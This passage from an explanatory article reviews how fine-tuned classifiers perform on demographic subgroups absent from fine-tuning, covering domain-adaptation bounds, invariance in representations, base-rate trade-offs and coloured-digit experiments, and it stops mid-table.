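# Zero-Shot Generalisation to Demographic Subgroups Unseen During Fine-Tuning

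## What it means for a group to be unseen, and how transfer to it is measured

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) studies a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even. The network did about as well on red digits when it was fine-tuned only on green digits as when it was fine-tuned only on red ones. But it did markedly worse on low digits when they were left out of fine-tuning.

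Zero-shot generalisation to unseen subgroups means that a model performs well on part of a population even though its fine-tuning data included no examples from that part. *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* (Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of pregnant women, whom clinical trials often exclude for safety reasons. A model may therefore be trained on trial records that include no pregnant women, and doctors may still use it for pregnant patients.

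### Pre-training, fine-tuning and representations

Developers usually build a classifier in two stages. In pre-training, they fit a network to a large and fairly general collection of data, such as photographs from the web or a million chest X-rays. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of labelled examples of the target task, such as X-rays labelled for whether there is fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). Fitting a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers it uses to compute an output from an input, until its outputs on the training examples are close to the labels.

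The layers before the network's last one reduce the input to a list of numbers called the representation. In the X-ray network that Alloula and colleagues trained, the list has 1,024 entries. The last layer, the classifier, takes a weighted sum of these numbers and outputs yes or no depending on the total. Two X-rays with nearly the same representation therefore get nearly the same total, and usually the same answer, however different the patients are.

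Fine-tuning methods differ in how much of the network they change. In last-layer fine-tuning, also known as linear probing, developers train only the final classifier and leave the pre-trained representation unchanged. In full fine-tuning, every layer can change. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) mostly uses full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) fall between the two. Developers freeze the original weights and add to some of the weight matrices a correction made by multiplying two thin matrices. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns has about a million entries, while a correction of rank 16, the rank Alloula and colleagues used for one X-ray model, needs only about 33,000. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on vision and language models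 and found no consistent pattern in bias between subgroups. LoRA made the bias worse in some cases, but did as well as full fine-tuning or better in many.

A subgroup is the part of the data that shares a value of some attribute, such as sex, age band, skin type or the angle of an X-ray. The boundaries are often crude. Alloula and colleagues split patients by age at 60 and by ethnicity into white and non-white, and they warn that a model being unaffected by the ethnicity split does not make ethnicity irrelevant in general. In their dataset of online comments, the subgroup for religion consists of comments that *mention* religion, whoever wrote them.

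Zero-shot generalisation to an unseen subgroup means that the model was fine-tuned without data from that subgroup. The term can mislead because "zero-shot" often means no fine-tuning at all for models such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. With those models, the user describes the task in words instead.

### Three ways a group can be missing

An unseen subgroup has no examples in the fine-tuning data, but the model may have been trained on examples of it earlier. Alloula and colleagues trained each base model on a random subset of the dataset, using the labels, and withheld a group only during fine-tuning. Every withheld group had therefore already influenced the model's representation. This mild form of absence is probably common in practice.

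A group can also be absent from pre-training. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a CLIP model from scratch on about 57 million natural photographs, after filtering out drawings, paintings and other "renditions". The model classified 17.8% of renditions correctly. When they replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, keeping the total unchanged, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8%, while accuracy on photographs barely changed, from 39.7% to 39.0%. On most rendition tests, models trained only on photographs stayed at around 40% of the accuracy of models trained on the same number of unfiltered web images, even as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. A sketch differs from a photograph far more than a photograph of a woman differs from one of a man, so excluding a demographic group may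 not reduce accuracy by the same amount.

It is also hard to be sure that a group was absent from the training data. An earlier study had pruned near-duplicates of the test images from CLIP's training data, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, around 11 million, were still renditions. In a collection of that size, it is safer to assume that some examples of a demographic group were present.

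In the remaining case, a group appears in the fine-tuning data but never with one of the labels. Kehrenberg and colleagues built a training set like this from green and purple twos and fours, leaving out only the purple fours. Every purple digit in it was therefore a two, and standard classifiers trained on it did no better than chance on purple digits.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, saw a weaker version of this in CLIP models. A model trained on several styles of picture, with no sketches among them, recognised 30.1% of the test sketches. Adding sketches of *other* objects to the training data lowered the figure to 28.1%. They suspected that the model may learn a shortcut, treating any sketch as one of the objects it has already seen sketched. When they replaced the added sketches with sketches of things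 that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%. The two-point loss from partial exposure is small, and with clipart in place of sketches there was no loss, but no gain either.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues show why results from one kind of absence do not carry over to another by analysing logistic regression, a simple model that computes a single weighted sum and is trained in small corrective steps. They prove that the final weights are the sum of a part determined by the fine-tuning data alone and whatever the starting weights contained in directions that the fine-tuning inputs do not span. Pre-training can affect the outcome only through the second part.

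Each coloured digit from the earlier example can be described by two coordinates, shape (−1 for a two, +1 for a four) and colour (0 for green, 1 for purple). The model multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds the results and classifies the digit as a four if the total is positive.

If fine-tuning contains no purple digits, every colour coordinate is 0, so the colour weight keeps its value from pre-training. That value should be near zero if pre-training included equal numbers of purple twos and fours, and the model should then classify purple digits correctly. If pre-training had no purple digits either, the weight keeps its arbitrary initial value throughout fine-tuning.

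If we put the purple twos back without the purple fours, each purple two pushes the colour weight down, towards "two", and no purple four pushes it back up. This does little harm when the digits are cleanly written, because shape is enough to tell them apart, but when they are smudged, colour becomes the easier cue and its weight can fall until the model labels purple fours as twos. Good pre-training does not prevent this, because the fine-tuning data now span both coordinates and so determine both weights.

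If a model performs well on a group that was missing only from fine-tuning, this is thus largely evidence about what it learned in pre-training. It is weak evidence about how the model would perform on a group that was also missing from pre-training, and weaker still for a group whose fine-tuning examples all have the same label.

An experiment with photographs of celebrities suggests that a model can be less robust when a group's labels are skewed in the fine-tuning data than when the group is missing altogether. In the dataset, CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use sex as a cue for hair colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on the whole dataset and, separately, on 64 images of women in which each photograph was paired with a copy whose hair had been digitally recoloured. They measured robustness by accuracy on whichever of four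 groups (blond and non-blond men and women) had the lowest, compared with what models without pre-training reach at the same overall accuracy. The model fine-tuned on the 64 images was more robust.

All of these are cases of subpopulation shift, in which the mix of subgroups differs between training and use. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, divide it into four basic kinds, which real datasets often combine:

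- Spurious correlation: an attribute goes together with a label in training but not in use, as purple does with "two".
- Attribute imbalance: training has far fewer examples with one value of an attribute than with another, for instance few women and many men.
- Class imbalance: one label is much rarer than another, as when most patients are healthy.
- Attribute generalisation: some value of an attribute has no training examples and turns up only in use.

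Transfer to an unseen subgroup is attribute generalisation. When a group is absent for only one label, the problem is closer to an extreme case of spurious correlation. Only three of the twelve datasets in Yang and colleagues' benchmark involve attribute generalisation, and none of those three divides its data by a personal trait.

### Allocation, the zero-shot gap and group disparity

Allocation is the share of a fine-tuning set that comes from a given subgroup. For each attribute, Alloula and colleagues made eleven fine-tuning sets of equal size, with allocations from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They fine-tuned a model on each set and tested every model on each subgroup separately. Because the size is fixed, each added X-ray of a woman replaces an X-ray of a man. The experiment therefore measures the effect of replacing one subgroup's examples with another's, which may differ from the effect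 of collecting more examples.

Two numbers summarise the outcome for a subgroup. Allocation sensitivity is the slope of the straight line that best fits performance plotted against allocation. The zero-shot gap is performance at 100% minus performance at 0%. Performance often means balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative examples, since a model that pronounces everyone healthy scores only 0.5 on that measure, however rare the disease. Here is an invented subgroup:

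| Allocation | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on the subgroup | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The zero-shot gap is 0.86 − 0.72 = 0.14. For the slope, the average allocation is 0.5 and the average accuracy is 0.80. Multiplying each point's distance from the average allocation by its distance from the average accuracy and adding the products gives (−0.5)(−0.08) + (0)(0.02) + (0.5)(0.06) = 0.07. Dividing that by the sum of the squared allocation distances, 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.5, gives a slope of 0.14, or 1.4 percentage points of accuracy for every ten points of allocation.

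The two measures agree here only because there are three evenly spaced points, so the middle one doesn't affect the slope. With eleven points they can differ a good deal. Suppose accuracy is 0.72 at 0% and 0.86 at every other allocation. The gap is still 0.14, but the slope falls to about 0.06. Such a group needs a few examples but gains nothing from a larger share. Real curves are somewhat like this. When Alloula and colleagues fitted slopes only to the outermost tenths of the range (0–10% and 90–100%), the slopes were about twice as steep on average. They used loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so a helpful allocation gives a *negative* slope.

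Neither measure captures fairness between groups. A group disparity compares two groups under one model, whereas the zero-shot gap compares two models on one group. Suppose a classifier scores 0.75 on women and 0.85 on men, whether it is fine-tuned only on women or only on men. The zero-shot gap for women is zero, but the disparity is ten points. Women may score lower because the disease is harder to see in their images, and changing the mix of men and women in the fine-tuning set will not help them. Alloula and colleagues found subgroups like this, which were among the worst served by the base model but whose scores barely changed with their allocation. There can also be a gap without a disparity. In the table above, the subgroup has a gap of 0.14 and scores 0.82 when it makes up half of the data. If the other half also scores 0.82, there is no disparity.

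### Marginal and class-conditional invariance

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's allocation matters little when the model represents it and the other groups alike. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two possible meanings of "alike". Under marginal invariance, the representation *z* has the same distribution in every subgroup *a*, so P(*z* | *a*) = P(*z*). Under class-conditional invariance, *z* has the same distribution in every subgroup *among examples with the same label* *y*, so P(*z* | *a*, *y*) = P(*z* | *y*).

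A representation can satisfy class-conditional invariance but not marginal invariance when groups have different base rates, that is, different shares of positive labels. In the chest X-rays that Alloula and colleagues used, 16% of the images from patients under 60 are labelled with pleural effusion, against 28% from older patients. Suppose a perfect model represents each image as a single number, 1 for effusion and 0 for none. Images with the same label get the same number in both age groups, so class-conditional invariance holds exactly. Marginal invariance fails because 28% of the older group's images get a 1, compared with 16% of the younger group's.

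To satisfy marginal invariance, this model must give a 1 to the same share of both groups, say 22%. Then at least 6% of the younger patients get a false alarm, and at least 6% of the older ones have an effusion that the model misses. A different share could shift errors from one group to the other, but it could not lower the minimum sum of the two error rates. The share of a group that a model flags cannot differ from the share that is ill by more than the model's error rate in that group. If the model flags the same share of both groups, their error rates must therefore add up to at least the difference in base rates, which is 12 percentage points here. Parikh and colleagues write this as *e*₀ + *e*₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|, with *e* for the error rates and π for the base rates.

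The loss in performance varies by dataset. Parikh and colleagues widened the difference in base rates in several datasets by deleting half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer. They then measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On a tabular benchmark called Dutch, AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71 when they encouraged marginal invariance, but only to 0.89 when they encouraged class-conditional invariance. On two chest X-ray tasks, either kind lowered AUROC by about 0.01, though their methods achieved invariance only approximately. Class-conditional invariance also aligns everyone who shares a label, which hides the difference when one group's patients tend to be more severely ill.

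The class-conditional comparison is the useful one for predicting transfer. Latent separation is the distance between two subgroups in the representation among examples with the same label. Alloula and colleagues measure it mainly by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With the perfect effusion model, the distance between the two age groups is 0.12 when labels are ignored, entirely because of base rates, and 0 within each label.

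## Theory: what similar representations guarantee and what they do not

If a network represents women and men similarly, a last layer fine-tuned only on men should also work for women, because the representation is its only input. Several theorems make this intuition precise, and several counterexamples show where it fails. Whether it holds depends largely on whether the groups' representations are similar overall or similar among people with the same label.

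### The domain-adaptation bound

Domain adaptation is the study of models that learn from one distribution of data, the source, and then face another, the target. Here the source is the group in the fine-tuning data and the target is the unseen group. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the guarantee on which much of the later work builds. For any classifier *h* in the class from which the developers choose,

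*e*ᵤ(*h*) ≤ *e*ₛ(*h*) + *d* + λ

Here *e*ₛ(*h*) is the classifier's error rate on the seen group and *e*ᵤ(*h*) is its error rate on the unseen group. The divergence *d* measures how differently the two groups are distributed, as far as this class of classifiers can detect. Any two classifiers in the class disagree with each other at some rate in each group, and *d* is the largest difference between those two rates over all possible pairs. The best joint error λ is the lowest sum of the two groups' error rates that any single classifier in the class can reach. If a classifier errs on 8% of the seen group, *d* is 0.05 and λ is 0.04, it errs on at most 17% of the unseen group.

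The proof compares *h* with *h*\*, the classifier with the lowest joint error. When *h* is wrong about someone in the unseen group, either *h*\* is also wrong or the two classifiers disagree, so the error of *h* on the unseen group is at most the error of *h*\* there plus their rate of disagreement. That rate is at most *d* higher than their rate of disagreement on the seen group, by the definition of *d*. On the seen group, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most *e*ₛ(*h*) + *e*ₛ(*h*\*) of the time. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because the errors of *h*\* on the two groups sum to λ.

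Developers can measure *e*ₛ(*h*) with the labels they have, and they can estimate the divergence from unlabelled examples of both groups. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell the groups apart. If the best one is wrong about 40% of each group, the region it assigns to one group contains 60% of that group and 40% of the other, a difference of 0.2. To estimate *d* itself, the second classifier must be able to mark off any region where two of the original classifiers disagree. But λ depends on the correct labels in the unseen group, which the developers do not have.

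Another version of the bound uses total variation distance in place of *d*. Ben-David and colleagues object that nobody can estimate total variation accurately from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions, and that it includes differences between the groups that no classifier in the class could use.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that when *d* is small but λ is not, a classifier can fail badly on the unseen group, even if each input has the same correct label in both groups. In one of its examples, points from the two groups alternate along a line, with every point from the seen group labelled 0 and every point from the unseen group labelled 1. The available classifiers are thresholds, which assign 1 to the left of some cut-off and 0 to the right. With a hundred points from each group, any stretch of the line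 holds almost equal shares of both, so *d* is at most 0.01. Yet a threshold that is right about the whole seen group is wrong about at least 99% of the unseen group. The paper also proves that a small λ is not enough by itself. Both results hold for every learning method that has no labels from the unseen group.

### Why similar groups respond alike to a change in the data

The domain-adaptation bound limits the level of error in the unseen group. Alloula and colleagues ask instead how much a group's accuracy can change when the fine-tuning mix changes. They compare two last layers on top of the same frozen representation, one fine-tuned without women, say, and the other on equal numbers of women and men. Suppose that the total variation distance between women's and men's representations is at most ε among the ill, and also at most ε among the healthy. Their theorem is that, for each group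 *a*,

|Acc′(*a*) − Acc″(*a*)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc′ − Acc″|

The left side is the change in the group's balanced accuracy from one model to the other. The last term is the change in balanced accuracy on the whole test population, women and men together. The proof has four steps:

1. Since the representation is fixed, a last layer just divides the space of representations into a "yes" region and a "no" region. Its accuracy on ill women is the probability that an ill woman's representation lies in the "yes" region, and its accuracy on healthy women is the probability that a healthy woman's lies in the "no" region.
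2. Since ε limits the difference in probability for every possible region, the model's accuracy on ill women is within ε of its accuracy on ill men, and likewise for the healthy.
3. Ill patients as a whole are a mixture of ill women and ill men, so the accuracy on all of them lies between the other two. It therefore differs from the accuracy on ill women by at most ε. More exactly, the limit is (1 − *s*)ε, where *s* is women's share of the ill patients.
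4. Averaging over the ill and the healthy, each model's balanced accuracy on women is within ε of its balanced accuracy overall. Getting from women's accuracy under one model to their accuracy under the other thus takes a step of at most ε, then the change in overall accuracy, then another step of at most ε.

If ε = 0.05 and the overall accuracies are 0.86 and 0.85, women's accuracy must lie between 0.81 and 0.91 under the first model and between 0.80 and 0.90 under the second. The largest possible change is 0.11, from 0.91 to 0.80.

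Alloula and colleagues round the factor 1 − *s* up to 1. If we keep the factor and women make up half of both the ill and the healthy, each step of 0.05 shrinks to 0.025 and the bound falls to 0.06. For a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, the factor is 0.9 and the bound is 0.10, compared with a bound of 0.02 for the other nine tenths. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small groups, which are the most likely to be missing from a dataset.

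The proof does not depend on the two last layers coming from different mixes, so it works for any two classifiers that take the same representation as input, even if one was written by hand. It also works at any layer, though the bound is seldom useful at early ones. For example, red and green digits do not overlap at all as raw pixels, so ε is 1 and the bound is at least 2, but accuracy can never change by more than 1.

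Full fine-tuning gives each model its own representation, which breaks the theorem's assumption. But step 4 still applies to each model separately, so the result survives if 2ε is replaced by the sum of the two models' distances. The catch is that developers would have to measure the distances after fine-tuning, when they have already decided what data to collect. (In practice, Alloula and colleagues found that the distances hardly moved.)

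In their experiments with last-layer fine-tuning, the overall term was small. The standard deviation of overall accuracy across allocations was 0.016 on the coloured digits and at most 0.002 on X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. Most of the bounds they computed were below 0.25, but every bound on skin lesions was above 0.5. The fitted slopes for balanced accuracy on skin lesions were nevertheless no steeper than about 0.02. The theorem allows much larger changes than occurred, so it cannot by itself explain why some groups were more sensitive than others.

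### Stable accuracy can still be poor accuracy

The theorem limits how much performance changes when a group is left out of fine-tuning, but performance can still be poor. If a network gives every image the same representation, the groups are perfectly alike and ε is 0, yet every classifier has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 in both groups, whatever the fine-tuning mix. The theorem also allows a large drop if leaving women out makes the model worse for men too, because the overall term then grows.

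When class-conditional invariance holds exactly, it does guarantee a level of accuracy on the unseen group, provided the model does well on the seen group. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the two groups' error rates then add up to at most twice the model's worst error rate on any one label in the seen group. Suppose a model misses 10% of ill men and gives 4% of healthy men a false alarm. If the representations are alike within each label, it makes each kind of mistake equally often with women, so its error rate for women is between 4% and 10%, however many of them are ill. If the representations are alike only to within ε = 0.05, the model could miss up to 15% of ill women and give up to 9% of healthy women a false alarm.

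Even exact class-conditional invariance does not make the model's risk estimates right for the unseen group. Parikh and colleagues show that, except in special cases, such invariance conflicts with calibration within each group. A model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it assigns a 40% risk, 40% are ill. In the effusion data, the base rate is 16% for patients under 60 and 28% for older ones. If a representation is four times as common among positive images as among negative ones in both groups, the odds of an effusion are 4 × 16 to 84 for a younger patient with that representation, a risk of 43%, and 4 × 28 to 72 for an older one, a risk of 61%. A model fine-tuned only on younger patients assigns 43% to both.

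This error is fairly easy to correct. Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate the unseen group's base rate from unlabelled examples. Suppose the model with the 10% and 4% error rates flags 29.8% of women. If π is the share of women who are ill, then 0.90π + 0.04(1 − π) = 0.298, which gives π = 0.30. The developers can then adjust the model's risk estimates to the new base rate. But the calculation assumes class-conditional invariance, which the developers cannot confirm from unlabelled examples.

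### Separation is not proof of sensitivity

Small separation is sufficient for a small change in accuracy, but not necessary. For example, the earlier classifier had a zero-shot gap of zero, yet it scored 0.75 on women and 0.85 on men. By step 2 of the proof, the distance between women and men must be at least 0.10 for at least one label, because their balanced accuracies differ by 0.10.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give a more general reason. A classifier can learn what it needs if the seen group includes enough examples like those in the unseen group, even if the proportions differ. Suppose half of ill men have a mild form of a disease and half a severe form, while 90% of ill women have the severe form. The distance between ill women and ill men is then at least 0.40, but a classifier that has learned to recognise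 both forms in men may still do well on women.

Johansson and colleagues illustrate this with two artificial problems. The seen group covers the whole range of the unseen group in one problem and only part of it in the other. The maximum mean discrepancy, a widely used measure of distance, is *larger* for the fully covered problem, even though a model can learn the right answer everywhere in that one. Their alternative measure counts only the places where examples from the seen group are scarce and examples from the unseen group are more common. It is 0 for the fully covered problem and 0.33 for the other.

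The theorem also uses a different distance from the one Alloula and colleagues measured. It uses the total variation distance between whole representations, which for their X-ray network means 1,024 numbers taken jointly. They compared the groups on one number at a time, using histograms with 50 bins, and averaged the results. The average can be far smaller than the joint distance. If one number separates the groups completely and the other 1,023 don't separate them at all, the average is about 0.001, while the joint distance is 1.

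The joint distance can be 1 even if each number in the representation, taken alone, has the same distribution in both groups. Suppose the representation consists of two numbers, each either +1 or −1. The two are always equal among ill men and always opposite among ill women, and the two possible pairs are equally common within each group. Each number is then +1 for half of the ill men and half of the ill women. But a last layer that adds the two numbers and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds 1 flags half of the ill men and none of the ill women.

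Small samples instead inflate the estimate, because random unevenness in a histogram looks like a difference between groups. The smallest group in the skin-lesion data had only 60 images, and there the measured distance was above 0.25 even for a random split. Alloula and colleagues' bounds are therefore rough estimates, not guarantees. This matters less if the aim is only to rank groups by expected sensitivity, and the averaged distances do correlate with measured sensitivity.

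A measure closer to the theorem seems possible. A last layer can only divide the space with a flat boundary, so the proof needs ε to cover only the regions on either side of such a boundary. Developers could train a linear classifier to tell women from men among patients with the same label, which applies the method of Ben-David and colleagues one label at a time. The best such classifier would find the largest difference that a last layer could act on, including the one in the two-number example. Developers would still need some labelled examples from the unseen group, as they do for the averaged measure.

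### How a linear classifier treats a group it never met

When groups are far apart, a last layer may transfer perfectly or fail completely, and the distance between them doesn't determine which. The following invented example shows how both can happen.

Suppose the representation has two coordinates. One, *u*, carries the label. The other, *g*, is +1 for everyone in the seen group and −1 for everyone in the unseen group, so the distance between the groups is 1 within each label. The last layer computes *u* + *vg* + *b* and predicts "ill" if the result is positive. For simplicity, the weight on *u* stays at 1, and fine-tuning only has to find *v* and *b*.

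In the seen group *g* is always 1, so only the sum *v* + *b* matters. Let *c* be the value of this sum that puts the threshold in the right place. Many pairs of values add up to *c*, and all of them fit the fine-tuning data equally well. But gradient descent, the usual training method, changes *v* and *b* by the same amount at every step, because both are multiplied by 1 in every example. If both start at zero, both end at *c*/2. This is also the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squares. In the unseen group *g* is −1, so the offset is −*v* + *b* = −*c*/2 + *c*/2 = 0.

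If healthy people have *u* = −1 and ill people have *u* = 1 in both groups, the right threshold is 0, so the offset *c* is 0 and the classifier transfers perfectly. If everyone's *u* is 2 higher, healthy people have 1 and ill people have 3, so the threshold should be 2 and *c* should be −2. The model applies this offset to the seen group but none to the unseen group, where it keeps the threshold at 0 and classifies everyone as ill. Balanced accuracy on the unseen group falls from 1 to 0.5, although the distance between the groups has not changed.

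A few labelled examples from the unseen group would largely solve the problem. The model would then have to satisfy both *b* + *v* = −2 and *b* − *v* = −2, so *v* = 0 and *b* = −2. Accuracy would rise sharply once the group's allocation exceeded zero and then level off.

The last layer's starting weights also matter, because fine-tuning on the seen group never changes the unseen group's offset, *b* − *v*. If the layer starts from its pre-trained weights instead of zero, an offset that was right for the unseen group stays right. This is a small-scale example of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' result that pre-training determines whatever the fine-tuning data leave unspecified.

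### Perfect overlap with opposite labels

In the linear example the groups are far apart, but transfer can also fail when they overlap completely. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a simple example. Inputs from the seen group are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 for those above −½. Inputs from the unseen group are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 for those below 1½. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½, and 0 elsewhere, labels every input in both groups correctly.

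Now let the representation add 1 to every input from the seen group and subtract 1 from every input from the unseen group. Both groups are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their distributions are identical, so marginal invariance holds exactly. But the label 1 belongs to the upper half of the range in the seen group and to the lower half in the unseen group. Whatever a classifier answers at a given point, it is right for one group and wrong for the other. For every classifier, therefore,

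*e*ₛ + *e*ᵤ = 1

A model that makes no errors on the seen group gets every case in the unseen group wrong. Random guessing would do better on the unseen group, since its error rate is one half in each group.

The example doesn't contradict the domain-adaptation bound. Before the transformation, a single classifier was right about both groups, so the best joint error λ was 0. Afterwards the divergence is 0 but λ is 1, so the bound allows an error rate of 1 on the unseen group. Zhao and colleagues also prove a version that replaces λ with a measure of how much the correct labelling rules of the two groups differ. This makes it clearer that similar inputs are not enough unless they also have similar labels.

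The example does not satisfy class-conditional invariance. Among people with label 1, the seen group fills the upper half of the range and the unseen group fills the lower half, so the distance between them is 1. The same is true of people with label 0. The theorem of Alloula and colleagues therefore gives no guarantee here.

A complete reversal like this is probably rare in practice, but a milder one is plausible. For example, a feature might suggest disease in young patients but be normal in old ones. A training method that rewards marginal invariance and accuracy on the seen group may represent both cases the same way. When Zhao and colleagues used such a method to transfer between sets of digits, accuracy on the new set rose quickly and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the original set kept rising.

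### The cost of ignoring base rates

In the example of Zhao and colleagues, half of each group has the label 1. When base rates differ, marginal invariance does damage even if the groups' labelling rules agree, as the effusion example showed. If 10% of the seen group and 30% of the unseen group are ill, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.20, the difference in base rates. The model flags the same share of both groups, and how the errors divide between them depends on that share:

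| Share flagged in both groups | Lowest possible error, seen group | Lowest possible error, unseen group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 20% | 0% |

Fine-tuning only on the seen group moves the model towards the top row. To classify everyone in the seen group correctly, the model has to flag exactly 10% of them. It then also flags 10% of the unseen group, where 30% are ill, so it misses at least two thirds of the ill people there.

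The overall error rate can hide this. Zhao and Gordon (2019) point out in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that the limit gives both groups equal weight, whatever their sizes. If the unseen group makes up 5% of the population and has an error rate of 20%, while everyone else's is zero, the overall error rate is only 1%.

The limit is lower when the groups are only roughly alike. If the total variation distance between the groups' whole representations, ignoring labels, is 0.05, the shares that the model flags can differ by up to 0.05, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.15 instead of 0.20. Zhao and colleagues derive a similar but much weaker limit from the Jensen–Shannon distance. With base rates of 10% and 30% and perfect alignment, it only requires the error rates to add up to about 0.02. Actual errors can be far above both limits. In the example with opposite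 labels, both limits are zero because the base rates are equal, but the error rates add up to 1.

Class-conditional invariance avoids this problem. However, *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) proves that a representation cannot have both kinds of invariance when base rates differ and the distributions for the different labels are linearly independent. With two labels, linear independence means that ill and healthy people have different distributions. If the groups have the same distribution within each label, the overall distance between them equals the difference in base rates times the distance between the ill and the healthy. The perfect effusion model separates the ill from the healthy completely, so its overall distance was the full difference in base rates, 0.12. The overall distance could be zero only if the representation carried no information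 about who is ill.

Class-conditional invariance also lasts longer than marginal invariance. A disease may become more common in one group, or doctors may adopt diagnostic criteria that detect it more often there. If ill and healthy people in each group still look as they did before, the model's representations remain alike within each label. Parikh and colleagues show that marginal invariance can disappear when base rates change, even if the model stays the same.

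### Information that the representation throws away

A representation makes two groups look more alike mainly by discarding information that distinguishes them. This is harmless if the information is irrelevant to the label, as colour is when classifying digits. If it is relevant, discarding it may affect one group more than the other.

Suppose a network gives the same representation to two kinds of shadow on an X-ray, one caused by fluid and the other by an old scar. Among patients with this representation, 90% have fluid in the seen group, but only 30% do in the unseen group. A classifier fine-tuned on the seen group will answer "fluid" for all of them, and will be wrong for 10% in the seen group and 70% in the unseen group. A radiologist looking at the full images could apply one rule to everyone, since each kind of shadow means the same thing in both groups. The classifier makes these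 errors only because the network represents both kinds of shadow the same way.

Johansson and colleagues analyse this problem in general and prove that replacing the inputs with a representation never increases the divergence in the domain-adaptation bound, but also never decreases the best joint error λ. A training method that measures only the divergence therefore cannot detect an increase in λ. The bound that Johansson and colleagues propose includes a separate term for the extra error that the loss of information causes in the unseen group. This term is zero if the representation is invertible, meaning that the input can be recovered from it. However, most useful representations are not invertible, and an invertible one cannot increase the overlap between the groups.

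Another of their examples shows that this term is also impossible to observe without labels from the unseen group. Each input has two coordinates between −1 and 1, and the correct label is 1 whenever the second coordinate is positive. The two coordinates always have opposite signs in the seen group and the same sign in the unseen group. The representation keeps only one of the coordinates.

Whichever coordinate the representation keeps, the two groups have identical distributions, and some threshold classifies everyone in the seen group correctly. If it keeps the second coordinate, the same threshold also classifies everyone in the unseen group correctly. If it keeps the first, the rule that works for the seen group is "1 if the coordinate is negative", which misclassifies everyone in the unseen group. Labelled data from the seen group and unlabelled data from the unseen group fit both choices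 equally well, so we cannot choose between them however much of either we have. One labelled example from the unseen group would be enough, because the two rules give opposite answers for everyone in it.

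## Controlled experiments with coloured digits

Researchers can recolour a digit without changing its shape, which lets them test the theory while holding everything else fixed. Most of these experiments start from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

### Telling odd digits from even ones

In their odd-or-even experiment, Alloula and colleagues coloured half of the digits red and half green. They grouped the images by colour, by whether the digit was below or above five, and, as a control, at random.

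Alloula and colleagues used a small two-layer convolutional network, which slides filters across an image to detect strokes and edges. They trained three base models from random weights, so the only pre-training was on the odd-or-even task itself, with 5,000 images drawn at random. They then fine-tuned only the last layer on 24,000 images, using the eleven allocations from 0% to 100%. Three random draws of data for each base model gave nine runs per allocation. The test set had 4,000 images.

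Accuracy on a group of digits dropped sharply as its share of the fine-tuning data fell. Accuracy was about the same for red and green digits at every allocation. Alloula and colleagues plot these curves but tabulate slopes only for their three real datasets, so the digits have no published zero-shot gap. Overall accuracy varied little, which is compatible with a sharp drop in one group because a model that gets worse at high digits may get better at low ones.

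As the theory would suggest, the images' representations clustered by digit but not by colour. Among digits with the same label, the average total variation distance between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green ones. The distance between colours was close to the distance between random groups.

The two-to-one ratio understates the contrast, because much of the smaller distance is probably noise. The test set has about 1,000 images for each combination of colour and label, so a 50-bin histogram averages 20 images per bin. Chance alone typically makes two such counts differ by about 5. If every bin differs by that much, the measured distance is ½ × 50 × 5/1,000, or about 0.12, even if the two groups have identical distributions. This distance is somewhat lower when the images are concentrated in fewer bins. A distance of 0.08 or 0.09 between red and green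 digits is therefore no evidence that the network represents them differently.

### What the design rules out

Red and green digits each made up half of the pre-training data, as did low and high digits. The base model was equally accurate on both groups in each pair, and half of the digits in every group were even. Rarity in pre-training, poor base-model accuracy and label imbalance therefore cannot explain the result, though they are common reasons to expect a group to benefit from more data.

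There is a small puzzle about the fives. Alloula and colleagues call the groups "below 5" and "over" and don't say where the fives belong. If all ten digits are equally common, no choice fits the reported shares:

| Where the fives go | Low digits' share of the data | Even digits among the low | Even digits among the high |
|---|---|---|---|
| High group | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Low group | 60% | 50% | 50% |
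| Neither | 56% | 60% | 50% |

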